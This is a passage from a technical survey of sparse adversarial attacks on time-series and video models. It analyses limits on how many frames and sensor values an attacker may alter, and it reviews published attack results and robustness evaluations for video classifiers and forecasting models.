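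Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, partly separate these cases. They verify networks that estimate a battery's charge and a turbine engine's remaining life, under noise that affects either one sensor or all of them, at either one instant or every instant. They limit each change to a percentage of the actual reading, so the size limit varies from value to value. Their noise on one sensor at every instant is a fixed set, which is narrower than the free set with $k = T$ and $m = 1$, although both alter at most one value per frame. With 17 sensors and 30 frames, an attacker who must alter the same sensor throughout has 17 choices, while one who can pick a different sensor in each frame has $17^{30}$, or about $8 \times 10^{36}$.

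The extra freedom can make an attack more harmful. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the readings of sensors A and B over two frames. The weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B in the first frame, and 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B in the second. With a size limit of 0.1, an attacker who alters A in the first frame and B in the second can shift the score by $0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.18$. An attacker who must alter the same sensor in both frames can shift it by only $0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.10$.

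The frames can be fixed too. Pal and colleagues' single-instant noise affects one given frame, so covering every one-frame attacker would take a separate proof for each frame. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues define their set with a free choice of time steps, but by default they attack only the last $rL$ steps. They do so because searching for the best steps takes a lot of computation and because steps closer to the forecast tended to be more vulnerable. Their default attacks therefore give a lower bound on the damage their full set allows, since other steps may do more damage.

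### Bounds on the norms

Because the attacker can alter at most $km$ values, each by at most $\epsilon$, every perturbation in the three-limit set satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le km$$
$$\|\delta\|_1 \le km\epsilon$$
$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{km}$$
$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The $L_2$ bound follows because the sum of squares has at most $km$ nonzero terms, none larger than $\epsilon^2$. An attacker who moves $m$ values by $\epsilon$ in each of $k$ frames reaches all four bounds at once, so none of them can be tightened.

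For the earlier classifier with 17 sensors and 30 frames, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 allowed up to 510 changes, an $L_1$ norm of 51 and an $L_2$ norm of about 2.26. If the attacker may alter only three frames and two values in each, these maximums fall to 6, 0.6 and about 0.245. They stay the same if the recording grows to 300 frames, because the bounds do not depend on $T$. If $k$ is a fixed fraction of the frames, as in the forecasting model, the bounds on the number of changes and the $L_1$ norm grow in proportion to the recording's length, and the $L_2$ bound grows with its square root.

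The bounds cannot replace the limits, because a perturbation can meet all four bounds and still fall outside the set. For example, changing one value by 0.1 in each of six frames gives the same four norms as changing two values by 0.1 in each of three frames, but it breaks a limit of three frames.

### Counting the patterns

A pattern is a choice of which values the attacker may alter. There are $\binom{T}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ frames and $\binom{d}{m}$ ways to choose $m$ values in one frame. The attacker makes the second choice separately in each of the $k$ frames, so the number of patterns is

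$$\binom{T}{k} \times \binom{d}{m}^k$$

Patterns with fewer changes need no separate count, because the attacker can leave a chosen value as it is. For the classifier with 30 frames and 17 sensors, the counts are:

| Frames, $k$ | Values per frame, $m$ | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 510 |
| 1 | 2 | 4,080 |
| 2 | 2 | 8,045,760 |
| 3 | 2 | 10,212,751,360 |
| 30 | 17 | 1 |

In the fourth row, there are 4,060 ways to choose the frames and 136 ways to choose two sensors in each frame, which gives $4{,}060 \times 136^3$, or about $1.02 \times 10^{10}$, patterns. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 118 days for a single input. The final row, the $L_\infty$ ball, is the largest set in the table but has only one pattern, because the attacker may change every value in every frame.

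Roth and colleagues print this count twice, with different exponents. Their formula for two levels raises $\binom{n}{\sigma}$ to the power $\sigma$, the number of entries per block. Their later, general formula uses the exponent $s$, the number of blocks. The second formula is correct and matches the upper bound they print next to the first. In the example, the first formula would give only about 75 million patterns.

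Grouping the changes into frames removes most of the attacker's choices. If the attacker could alter any six of the 510 values, there would be about $2.37 \times 10^{13}$ patterns, over 2,300 times as many as with the grouping. In compressed sensing, having fewer possible patterns makes a signal easier to recover. Roth and colleagues show that knowing the block structure reduces the number of random measurements sufficient for guaranteed recovery by an amount that scales with $s(\sigma - 1)\ln(N/s)$, where $N$ is the number of blocks. They tested signals with 30 blocks of 100 entries, in which 4 active blocks had 20 nonzero entries each. Their method recovered the signals from fewer measurements than a standard method that ignores the blocks, in about the same running time.

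For each pattern, the permitted perturbations form a box in which the altered values range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and the rest are zero. The three-limit set is the union of these boxes. Each box is convex, but the union is not, unless $k = T$ and $m = d$. For example, if $k = 3$, the set contains a perturbation that alters frames 1 to 3 and another that alters frames 4 to 6, but not their average, which alters six frames. Averaging can also break a value limit, as in the earlier example with two sensors.

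### The worst case for a linear score

For a linear score, the attacker does not need to search through the patterns. Suppose a classifier multiplies every value $x_{t,i}$ by a weight $w_{t,i}$, adds up the results and gives one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. A perturbation changes the score by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{t,i}\,\delta_{t,i}$$

To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each chosen value by $\epsilon$ in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. This lowers the score by $\epsilon|w_{t,i}|$. The attacker can find the best values to alter in two steps:

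1. In each frame, add up the $m$ largest absolute weights. Call the sum $A_t$.
2. Add up the $k$ largest of the sums $A_1, \ldots, A_T$ and multiply the total by $\epsilon$.

This gives the exact worst case, because each value's effect on the score is independent of the others. In any frame the attacker alters, it does best to change the $m$ values with the largest absolute weights. Each altered frame then contributes $A_t$, so the attacker chooses the frames with the largest $A_t$. If the size limits differ between sensors, the attacker ranks the values by $\epsilon_i|w_{t,i}|$ instead.

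Here is an example with four frames of three values and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| | Weights | $A_t$ for $m = 1$ | $A_t$ for $m = 2$ | $A_t$ for $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Frame 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Frame 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the clean score is 0.25, so the attacker has to lower it by more than 0.25 to change the label. The largest possible reduction for each pair of limits is:

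| | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| $k = 4$ | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The bottom-right cell corresponds to the $L_\infty$ attacker, who can lower the score by 0.37 and change the label. An attacker limited to two frames and two values in each can lower the score by only 0.20, which is too little to change the label. With two frames and three values in each, the attacker can bring the score to exactly zero, and whether the label changes depends on how the classifier treats ties.

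A cap of four changes placed anywhere gives a different answer from $k = m = 2$, which also allows four changes. Under the cap, the attacker can change the values with the four largest weights, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and lower the score by 0.23. Three of these weights are in frame 3, and a limit of two values per frame would forbid changing all three.

The most vulnerable frame also depends on the value limit. If the attacker may alter one frame, frame 2 is the most vulnerable when $m = 1$ because it has the largest single weight. The two frames tie when $m = 2$, and frame 3 is the most vulnerable when $m = 3$ because its weights have the largest sum. Ranking frames by their total weight before considering the value limit would therefore select frame 3 when $m = 1$, giving a reduction of 0.05 instead of the 0.09 that frame 2 allows.

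Neural networks are not linear, so the effect of changing two values together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The linear calculation is still useful for certificates because some proofs bound a network's output with linear functions and then compute the worst case of those functions. Lin and Hong do this with a norm ball around each frame.

### The budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim worked with a similar idea in robust optimization in 2003 and 2004. Robust optimization looks for a decision that still works well under the worst data in a given set. For example, a delivery company may have to choose a route when the travel time on each road is uncertain. Road $i$ takes $c_i$ minutes normally and up to $d_i$ minutes longer in bad traffic. Planning for the worst delay on every road at once would be very cautious, so the model gives an imaginary adversary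 a budget, $\Gamma$, for causing delays. Road $i$ takes $c_i + d_i z_i$ minutes, where

$$0 \le z_i \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i z_i \le \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 4$, the adversary can cause the full delay on four roads or half of it on eight. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes the model's popularity partly to how little computation it needs. If the original combinatorial problem is solvable in polynomial time, the robust version is too.

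In the linear score, the delay $d_i$ corresponds to $\epsilon|w_{t,i}|$ and $\Gamma$ to the total number of changes. A budget of four therefore gives 0.23 in the example above, the same as four changes placed anywhere. Spreading the budget over more values does not help the adversary, because in a linear score, using the whole budget on the values with the largest effect is always at least as good.

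One overall budget, like a cap on $L_0$, does not restrict how the changes are grouped. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Locally Budgeted Uncertainty* (2020) divides the uncertain costs into regions and gives each region its own budget. If each frame is a region with a budget of $m$, the result is a value limit with no frame limit. In the example, a budget of two per frame gives 0.29, the entry for $k = 4$ and $m = 2$.

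Adding a budget for the frames themselves produces a convex version of the three-limit set. Let $u_{t,i} = |\delta_{t,i}|/\epsilon$ be the share of the size limit that the attacker uses on each value, and let $z_t$ be the share of frame $t$ that the attacker uses. The conditions are

$$0 \le u_{t,i} \le z_t \le 1$$
$$\sum_i u_{t,i} \le m z_t \quad \text{for every } t$$
$$\sum_t z_t \le k$$

If every $z_t$ is 0 or 1, at most $k$ frames can change. For a linear score, the largest contribution from frame $t$ is $\epsilon z_t A_t$, so the attacker does best by setting $z_t = 1$ for the $k$ frames with the largest sums $A_t$, which gives the worst case already calculated. The convex set therefore has the same maximum as the three-limit set for every linear score, which makes it the smallest convex set that contains the three-limit set.

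For a nonlinear model, the two sets can give different answers. With $T = 30$, $d = 17$, $k = 3$, $m = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the convex set includes a perturbation that changes all 510 values by about 0.0012, which an attacker limited to three frames could not make. A proof over the convex set also holds for the smaller set, but an attempt to find one may fail because of perturbations that the limits forbid.

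Choosing the limits is a separate problem from computing with them. According to the 2026 paper on budgeted sets, researchers have studied these sets for well over 20 years but still largely lack a principled way to construct them from data. Choosing $k$ and $m$ for an attacker is probably harder. Engineers can base a size limit on measured noise, as Fink and colleagues did at CERN, but clean recordings don't show how many sensors someone could tamper with.

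### Projecting onto the set

The projection of a perturbation is the nearest perturbation that respects the limits. Iterative attacks need this operation because their steps often lead outside the permitted set. Let $a$ be the proposed perturbation, and measure distance by $L_2$. The projection has four steps:

1. Clip every value $a_{t,i}$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Call the result $c_{t,i}$.
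2. Calculate the squared distance saved by keeping the clipped value instead of setting it to zero:

$$g_{t,i} = a_{t,i}^2 - (a_{t,i} - c_{t,i})^2$$

3. In each frame, keep the $m$ clipped values with the largest savings and set the rest to zero. Add up the savings of the values kept.
4. Keep the $k$ frames with the largest totals and set the other frames to zero.

The procedure combines two published ones. Croce and Hein clip each pixel, calculate the same saving and keep the $k$ best pixels, which covers the case $m = d$. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) also clips before ranking, but ranks single values instead of pixels. Eisert and colleagues keep the $\sigma$ largest entries in each block and then the $s$ blocks with the largest $L_2$ norms, without a size limit.

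To see why the combination is exact, start with the perturbation that is zero everywhere. Its squared distance from $a$ is the sum of all the $a_{t,i}^2$. Keeping a value and clipping it reduces this sum by $g_{t,i}$, the largest reduction possible for that value. The reduction is never negative, because the clipped value is at least as close to $a_{t,i}$ as zero is, and it does not depend on which other values the attacker keeps. The nearest permitted perturbation is therefore the one with the largest total reduction, and steps 3 and 4 find it for the same reason that the two steps for the linear score find the worst case.

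This argument is necessary because projecting onto two sets in turn does not always give the projection onto their intersection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that projecting in turn works for an $L_\infty$ ball and the valid range of an image. For an $L_2$ ball and the same range, the result satisfies both constraints but is generally not the projection onto their intersection.

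The shortcut can also fail for the three limits. In this example, $\epsilon = 1$, $m = 3$ and $k = 1$, so the attacker may keep only one frame:

| | Proposed values | Sum of squares before clipping | Sum of squares after clipping | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Frame 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Frame 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last three columns use only the best three values in each frame, so the 0.5 in frame 3 does not count. Eisert and colleagues' procedure would keep frame 1 if clipping came after it and frame 3 if clipping came first. The correct choice is frame 2, which leaves a squared distance of 14.25, compared with 15.25 for frame 1 and 17.25 for frame 3.

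If all values in a frame have the same size limit, the attacker can rank them by the absolute size of their proposed changes, because the saving grows with that size. This ranking can fail when the limits differ. For example, if sensor A has a limit of 0.1 and a proposed change of 3, and sensor B has a limit of 1 and a proposed change of 1, keeping A saves 0.59 and keeping B saves 1. B is therefore the better choice despite its smaller proposed change.

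Eisert and colleagues report that their projection procedure runs in average time proportional to the number of entries, and that a computer can process the blocks in parallel. Calculating the savings adds only a few operations per value. Two frames can have equal savings, so more than one perturbation may tie as the nearest to the proposed one.

Requiring the attacker to change the same sensors in every altered frame makes the set smaller but can make projecting onto it much harder. Eisert and colleagues call this stricter pattern bisparse and state that projecting onto it is NP-hard. The projection is hard because the best choice of sensors depends on which frames the attacker alters, and vice versa.

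Some fixed sets are still easy to project onto. If the defender knows which sensors are exposed, the calculation can ignore the others. If every frame may change, the attacker can add up each sensor's savings over the whole recording and keep the $m$ sensors with the largest totals, much as Roth and colleagues suggest for signals whose blocks share one pattern. With 17 sensors and $m = 2$, a computer can also try all 136 pairs, finding the best $k$ frames for each. With 200 sensors and $m = 10$, there are over $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations.

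## Limiting how many frames change

The two-step calculation for a linear score does not work for most neural networks, so an attacker with a frame limit has to search for the best frames. Gradients are very useful for deciding how to alter a given frame but less useful for choosing which frames to alter, because a frame is either altered or not, and the attacker cannot move gradually from one choice to another. In a 40-frame video, there are 40 ways to choose one frame, 91,390 ways to choose four and about 77 million ways to choose eight.

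Under a tighter frame limit, an attacker may succeed less often, need larger changes in the frames they still alter, or need more computation to find good frames to alter.

### Fixing the frames in advance

The simplest method is to choose the frames before the attack starts. A mask holds a 1 for each frame the attacker may alter and a 0 for every other frame. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask removes any changes to the other frames, and an ordinary gradient method can then optimize the remaining changes. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) attacked video classifiers this way in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. Choosing the frames in advance also reduced computation time. One step took 2.85 seconds when the attack could change all 40 frames of a video and 0.09 seconds when it could change only one.

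The drawback of a preset mask is that the result depends on which frames it selects. An attack on the twentieth frame may succeed even if an attack on the first fails. A preset mask is most realistic for an attacker who cannot choose the frames, such as someone who can interfere only at the start of a recording.

### A penalty that favours few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su also let the attack choose its own frames, using a penalty that makes it cheaper to concentrate the changes. The penalty is the $L_{2,1}$ norm, which measures the $L_2$ length of the change in each frame and adds up the lengths:

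$$\|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2$$

Here are two perturbations of a sequence with two frames and two values per frame:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_{2,1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame altered | 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Both frames altered | 3, 0 | 0, 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Both perturbations contain the same changes, so their $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms are equal. The second has a higher $L_{2,1}$ norm because it alters both frames.

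The attack minimizes $\lambda\|\delta\|_{2,1} - J$, where $J$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty leaves some frames unchanged. Suppose that a change of length 1 raises the loss by 1 in frame 1 and by 0.8 in frame 2, and that the attacker needs to raise it by 1 in total. The $L_{2,1}$ penalty is 1 for changing only frame 1, 1.25 for changing only frame 2, and somewhere in between for any mixture, so the attack with the smallest penalty leaves frame 2 alone. Under an $L_2$ penalty, the best attack changes both frames, frame 1 by about 0.61 and frame 2 by about 0.49, for an $L_2$ norm of 0.78.

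However, the penalty does not limit the number of frames that change. Changing ten frames by a length of 0.1 each gives the same $L_{2,1}$ norm as changing one frame by a length of 1. A higher $\lambda$ makes the perturbation smaller overall and tends to leave more frames unchanged, but the attacker cannot use it to set an exact number of altered frames, such as four.

Wei, Zhu and Su tested the attack on UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short videos showing 101 kinds of human action. Their classifier used one network to extract features from each image and a recurrent network to combine them over time. Under the penalty, the changes shrank over the course of a video and were almost zero in the later frames. Since "almost zero" still counts as altered under a frame limit, they then used masks to keep every frame after the first few completely clean:

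| Altered frames (of 40) | Videos misclassified | Mean change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Altering 8 frames instead of 40 caused just as many misclassifications, but the mean change was almost nine times larger. With one altered frame, the mean change was about 28 times larger than with 40, and the attack failed on 40% of the videos. These means probably cover only the altered frames. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and the one-frame mean of 1.93 covered the whole video, the altered frame would have a mean change of 77. That would be plainly visible, but Wei, Zhu and Su describe the altered frames as looking the same as the originals.

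The attack penalized the size of the changes but set no fixed limit on it, so the table does not show the effect of lowering $k$ while keeping $\epsilon$ constant. With a fixed limit, the success rate would probably have fallen faster, because the attack could not have compensated for fewer frames by changing each one more.

### How early changes carry forward

Wei, Zhu and Su checked whether changes to early frames carry through a recurrent network's hidden state to later, clean frames. They altered only the first eight frames of four example videos and looked at the label the classifier gave at each frame. The classifier kept giving wrong labels at the clean frames that followed, except for the last four frames of one video.

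They also altered the first 20 frames of each video and compared different ways of combining frames. The attack fooled an LSTM and a GRU, two kinds of recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, on 100% of the videos. The rate was 95.2% for a plain recurrent network and 87.3% for a network that averages the features of all frames. Averaging involves no memory, so most of these attacks could have succeeded without any carry-over, since changing half the frames may alter the average enough. The wrong labels at clean frames are therefore better evidence of carry-over than the differences in success rate.

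### Ranking the frames

An attacker can also score every frame, for example by the size of the loss gradient at that frame, and alter those with the highest scores. These scores are quick to compute because one pass through the network gives the gradient for every frame. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the clean input, and scoring each frame separately ignores how changes to different frames interact. Two frames may each have a large gradient because they affect the same feature, in which case changing both may have little more effect than changing one.

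A black-box attacker cannot compute this gradient, but can measure each frame's effect on the output. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, did this with access to only the classifier's top label and its probability. Their attack on a video works as follows:

1. Take a video from another class and subtract the clean video from it. Adding this difference to the clean video would turn it into the other video.
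2. Remove the difference from one frame at a time, and record how confident the classifier remains in the wrong label. If its confidence stays high, that frame is not important to the attack.
3. Restore frames to their clean state, starting with the least important. Keep a smaller set of altered frames if the label is still wrong and the average change needed stays below a bound, $\omega$.
4. Use further queries to find a smaller change to the remaining frames that still gives a wrong label.

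Restoring one frame at a time can give a misleading ranking. If changing either of two frames is enough to cause the wrong label, restoring just one has little effect, so both appear unimportant. Checking the label again after each frame is restored reduces this problem, because the check would detect that restoring both had corrected the label.

In a test on 30 UCF101 videos of 16 frames each, the attack altered about 12 frames per video when $\omega$ was set to 3, with a mean change of 3.97 in those frames. Without the bound, it altered about 2.6 frames per video, but the mean change doubled to 7.96. The attack succeeded on every video in both cases. Wei, Zhu and Su found the same trade-off in a network that passes a state from one frame to the next, whereas this test used C3D, which processes several frames together.

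Searching for the frames also uses queries. In the main tests, frame selection reduced the median number of queries needed to cause any wrong label in C3D on UCF101 from 17,998 to 16,292. For a recurrent classifier on the same videos, it raised the median from 12,360 to 14,714. Frame selection added more queries when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. The median rose from about 208,000 to 313,000 for C3D and from 445,000 to 567,000 for the recurrent classifier, and about 40% of the queries were used to choose frames. The paper's headline reduction in queries of more than 28% also required restricting the changes to salient regions within each frame.

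### Searching for frames and changes together

The best frame to alter depends on what changes the attacker can make to it, so some attacks search for the frame and the change together. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that alternates between two steps. The first uses Bayesian optimization to predict from earlier trials which frame is most worth trying next. The second uses gradients to find a strong change to that frame, and the resulting loss is used in the next prediction.

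They altered one frame in each 40-frame video and tested three classifiers: a recurrent one (CNN+LSTM), one designed for single images (Inception-v3), and I3D, which processes all the frames of a video together. On UCF101, they compared altering the first frame with altering a chosen one:

| Classifier | First frame altered | Chosen frame altered |
|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 68.9% | 70.4% |
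| I3D | 47.6% | 99.9% |

Choosing the frame made almost no difference for the recurrent classifier, probably because the search often picked an early frame anyway. This fits the idea that early changes carry forward. For I3D, choosing the frame raised the success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%. The result was similar on a second dataset, HMDB51. Mu and colleagues summarize the success rate against I3D as 99.5% to 100%.

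To check the search, they also tried every frame on 100 videos. This gave the same success rates as the search for all three classifiers but took 70 seconds per video instead of 16. Trying every frame is possible when $k = 1$ because there are only 40 choices, but the same check for eight frames would have to cover 77 million combinations.

The attack on I3D warped the image as well as adding noise, so its result is not evidence about a small limit on the size of each change. Warping moves pixels a short distance, which can turn a black pixel white at the edge of a dark object. Mu and colleagues limited the changes with a structural similarity score, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The attack on a chosen frame fooled I3D on 96.2% of videos when the required similarity was 0.96, but on only 35.4% when it was 0.98.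 Tightening the limit modestly therefore reduced the success rate more than removing the choice of frame did in the main test.

Adding only noise to the first frame fooled I3D on 10.1% of videos, compared with 30.0% for warping alone and 47.6% for both together. The tests with a chosen frame combined noise and warping, so they do not show how much a better choice of frame would have improved the noise-only attack, which is the most relevant to the three-limit set.

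*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. One agent selects frames and another selects a patch within each. Both earn a reward when the classifier becomes less confident in its original label, and the frame-selecting agent also earns one based on how many frames it selects. Once the attack succeeds, a final step removes unnecessary changes.

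Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested this on four video classifiers and two datasets, using blur, dead pixels or random noise as the change. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100%, and the average number of queries ranged from 203 to 8,710. In a smaller comparison, the mean change was 0.81 with both agents, 0.975 with only the patch-selecting agent and 1.021 with only the frame-selecting agent. They do not report how many frames the attack altered, so these success rates cannot be matched to a frame limit.

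### Limiting the fraction of steps in forecasts

The most direct test of a frame limit combined with a size limit comes from forecasting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter at most a fraction $r$ of the time steps, each by at most $\epsilon$, which they scale to the variability of the input. They tested six forecasting models (TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS) without further training. The eight datasets covered road traffic, cloud computing, electricity use, an electrical transformer, retail sales, weather, solar power and births in the United States.

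Each model read 128 past steps. The attacks used 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both $r$ and $\epsilon$, which gives 16 combinations. With these values of $r$, the attacker could alter 32, 64, 96 or all 128 steps. PGD, a gradient-based attack, ran for 300 iterations. SimBA, a black-box attack, tried changes in random directions and kept those that increased the attacker's objective.

The main score is the increase in forecast error divided by the error on clean data, so a score of 1 means that the error doubled. The following table gives the range over the eight datasets, with each dataset's score averaged over all the combinations of $r$ and $\epsilon$:

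| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable to PGD. Its highest score, 48.79, was on the solar data, where its clean error was 36% of the average reading. That score would bring the error to about 18 times the average reading. An operator would probably notice a forecast that far off, so the score is better evidence of instability than of a stealthy attack.

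A relative score can also exaggerate the damage to accurate models, because it divides by the error on clean inputs, which is small for those models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why short-term forecasts usually seemed more vulnerable than long-term ones, which have larger errors on clean inputs.

Setting $r = 1$ gives the $L_\infty$ limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the error generally rose as either $r$ or $\epsilon$ increased, so limiting the number of altered steps reduced the damage. The table doesn't show by how much, because its averages include the $r = 1$ attacks. Separate results for each $r$ would show whether altering a quarter of the steps does a quarter of the damage or most of it.

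With $r = 0.5$, increasing the input length from 128 to 512 steps improved forecasts on clean data but raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. The attacker could alter half the steps in each input, so the longer input also raised the number of alterable steps from 64 to 256. An experiment could separate the two effects by using $r = 0.125$ for the longer input, which would keep that number at 64.

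### Which steps to alter

Even with 128 steps and $r = 0.25$, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose the altered steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient at each step and recorded the 25 steps where it was largest. Steps near the end of the known data, where the forecast begins, appeared most often. In the recurrent video classifier, by contrast, early frames were good targets. A forecast for the next hour may depend heavily on the last few readings, while a video classifier has to combine evidence from the whole recording.

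The default of altering only the last $rL$ steps fits an attacker who recently gained access to a sensor. It does not test an attacker who can alter only older data, or one who spreads the changes over the whole input. Which steps are altered may matter especially for Moirai, which was sensitive at particular positions across different datasets, possibly because it groups its input into fixed patches. An attacker who knew those positions might do more damage by altering the same number of steps.

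The frame limit may also apply differently to some of the black-box attacks. One version of SimBA builds its perturbations from waves, and for that version the paper uses $r$ for the fraction of low-frequency waves available. A single wave changes nearly every time step, so limiting the number of waves does not limit the number of frames that change.

### Steering a forecast

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried to push the forecasts towards chosen targets. They created each target by scaling the original forecast, flipping it, adding a steady drift, or shifting only part of it. For these attacks, the score is the fraction by which the attack reduced the forecast's distance to the target, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no progress.

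PGD scored between 0.58 and 0.80 on TimesFM when the target changed the whole forecast, but only between 0.27 and 0.47 when it shifted one section. Scores on UniTS were as low as −6.16 for shifts of one section, so the attacked forecast ended up much further from the target than the original forecast. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that local targets are harder to reach because the models smooth their forecasts over time.

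Negative scores only weakly support this explanation. Leaving the input unchanged is always allowed and scores 0, so a search that ended at −6.16 found a perturbation worse than no change. A better perturbation might have reached the target.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Higher limits sometimes made the targeted attacks less successful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overshooting the target, but a higher limit still allows every change that a lower one does, so the drop in success must come from how the attack searches for changes.

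The results for TimeMoE show the same problem in another way. PGD has full access to the model, but SimBA did more damage on all eight datasets. On the weather data, for example, PGD scored 0.04 and SimBA scored 0.41. A white-box attacker could also use SimBA, so the low PGD scores do not measure the model's robustness to a white-box attacker.

TimeMoE contains several sub-networks and a gate that selects which of them process each input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gate disrupts the gradients. A small change to the input can switch it to another sub-network, and a gradient calculated beforehand does not account for this switch. Chronos and TabPFN-TS block gradients more completely because they sort values into bins. A tiny change usually leaves a value in the same bin and has no effect, so the gradient does not show whether a slightly larger change would matter. The two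 models were therefore tested only with black-box attacks.

Larger versions of the forecasting models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but vulnerability to black-box attacks showed no clear pattern with model size. Larger models may be less robust, or gradients may be more useful for attacking them.

A poor choice of frame can hide a vulnerability. If Mu and colleagues had altered only the first frame, about half of the videos would have seemed safe from a one-frame attack on I3D, although nearly all were vulnerable to a change in some other frame. Even trying every frame would not prove that a video is safe, because the gradient search within each frame can miss a successful attack.

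The number of queries also matters. Wei, Chen and colleagues reported a 100% success rate against C3D on UCF101, but Ramesh Babu and colleagues reported only 30% for the same attack, model and dataset. The later comparison states a limit of 10,000 queries, which could explain much of the difference, since the attack originally needed a median of 12,940 or more. However, it also lists an average of 14,160 queries for this attack, so the limit may not have applied to every attack in the table.

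### Choosing when to act on a live stream

An attacker can compare all the frames of a recorded video before altering any, but on a live stream must decide whether to alter each frame without seeing the later ones. The attacker can instead prepare a perturbation in advance. Wei, Zhu and Su computed a single perturbation from their training videos, and it fooled the classifier on 95.2% of new videos. By default, their experiments altered the first 20 of 40 frames.

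An attacker can also wait to change the input until the forecast is unusually uncertain. *INTARG* attacks a network that forecasts electricity use one step ahead from a short window of recent readings. A second component gives each forecast a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. For a target rate of 10%, the attack acts when the current interval is at least as wide as the cutoff for the widest 10% of recent intervals. This cutoff changes with the data, so the attacker does not have to know in advance how wide the intervals will be.

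*INTARG* describes a wide interval as a sign that the forecaster is confident, but a wide interval usually means the opposite. A forecast of 10 to 30 degrees is less confident than one of 19 to 21 degrees, and the paper explains that intervals widen when demand is volatile. The rule as written therefore triggers the attack when the forecaster is least certain.

The tests used two household electricity datasets, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. *INTARG* reports an error up to 2.42 times higher than under a non-selective attack with a similar attack rate. This figure compares two attacks and does not measure the increase over the clean error.

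Both errors cover only the attacked steps. *INTARG* chooses steps with wide intervals, where forecasts are probably worse even without an attack. The paper does not give the clean error at the attacked steps, so we cannot tell how much of the error the attack caused. Results on the first dataset suggest that this clean error may be large. Tripling $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error of the non-selective iterative attack from 0.129 to 0.287, but the error of the selective one only from 0.280 to 0.310. If the perturbation caused most of the selective attack's error, tripling its size would probably have raised that error more, unless the attack was already close to the most damage it could do.

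The target rate also doesn't strictly limit how many frames change. If the intervals keep getting wider for an hour, nearly every new width may exceed the threshold, and the attack will act at almost every step. Each forecast depends on a window of readings, so an attack on one forecast may alter several frames. Attacking 10% of forecasts could therefore alter more than 10% of the readings.

### Training against masks over time

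Developers can also use frame selection to train more robust systems. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, trained an anomaly detector, which gives a high score to unusual sensor data, together with a second network that tries to raise its score on normal data. The second network produces a mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each frame. The altered sequence is

$$\tilde{X} = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot B$$

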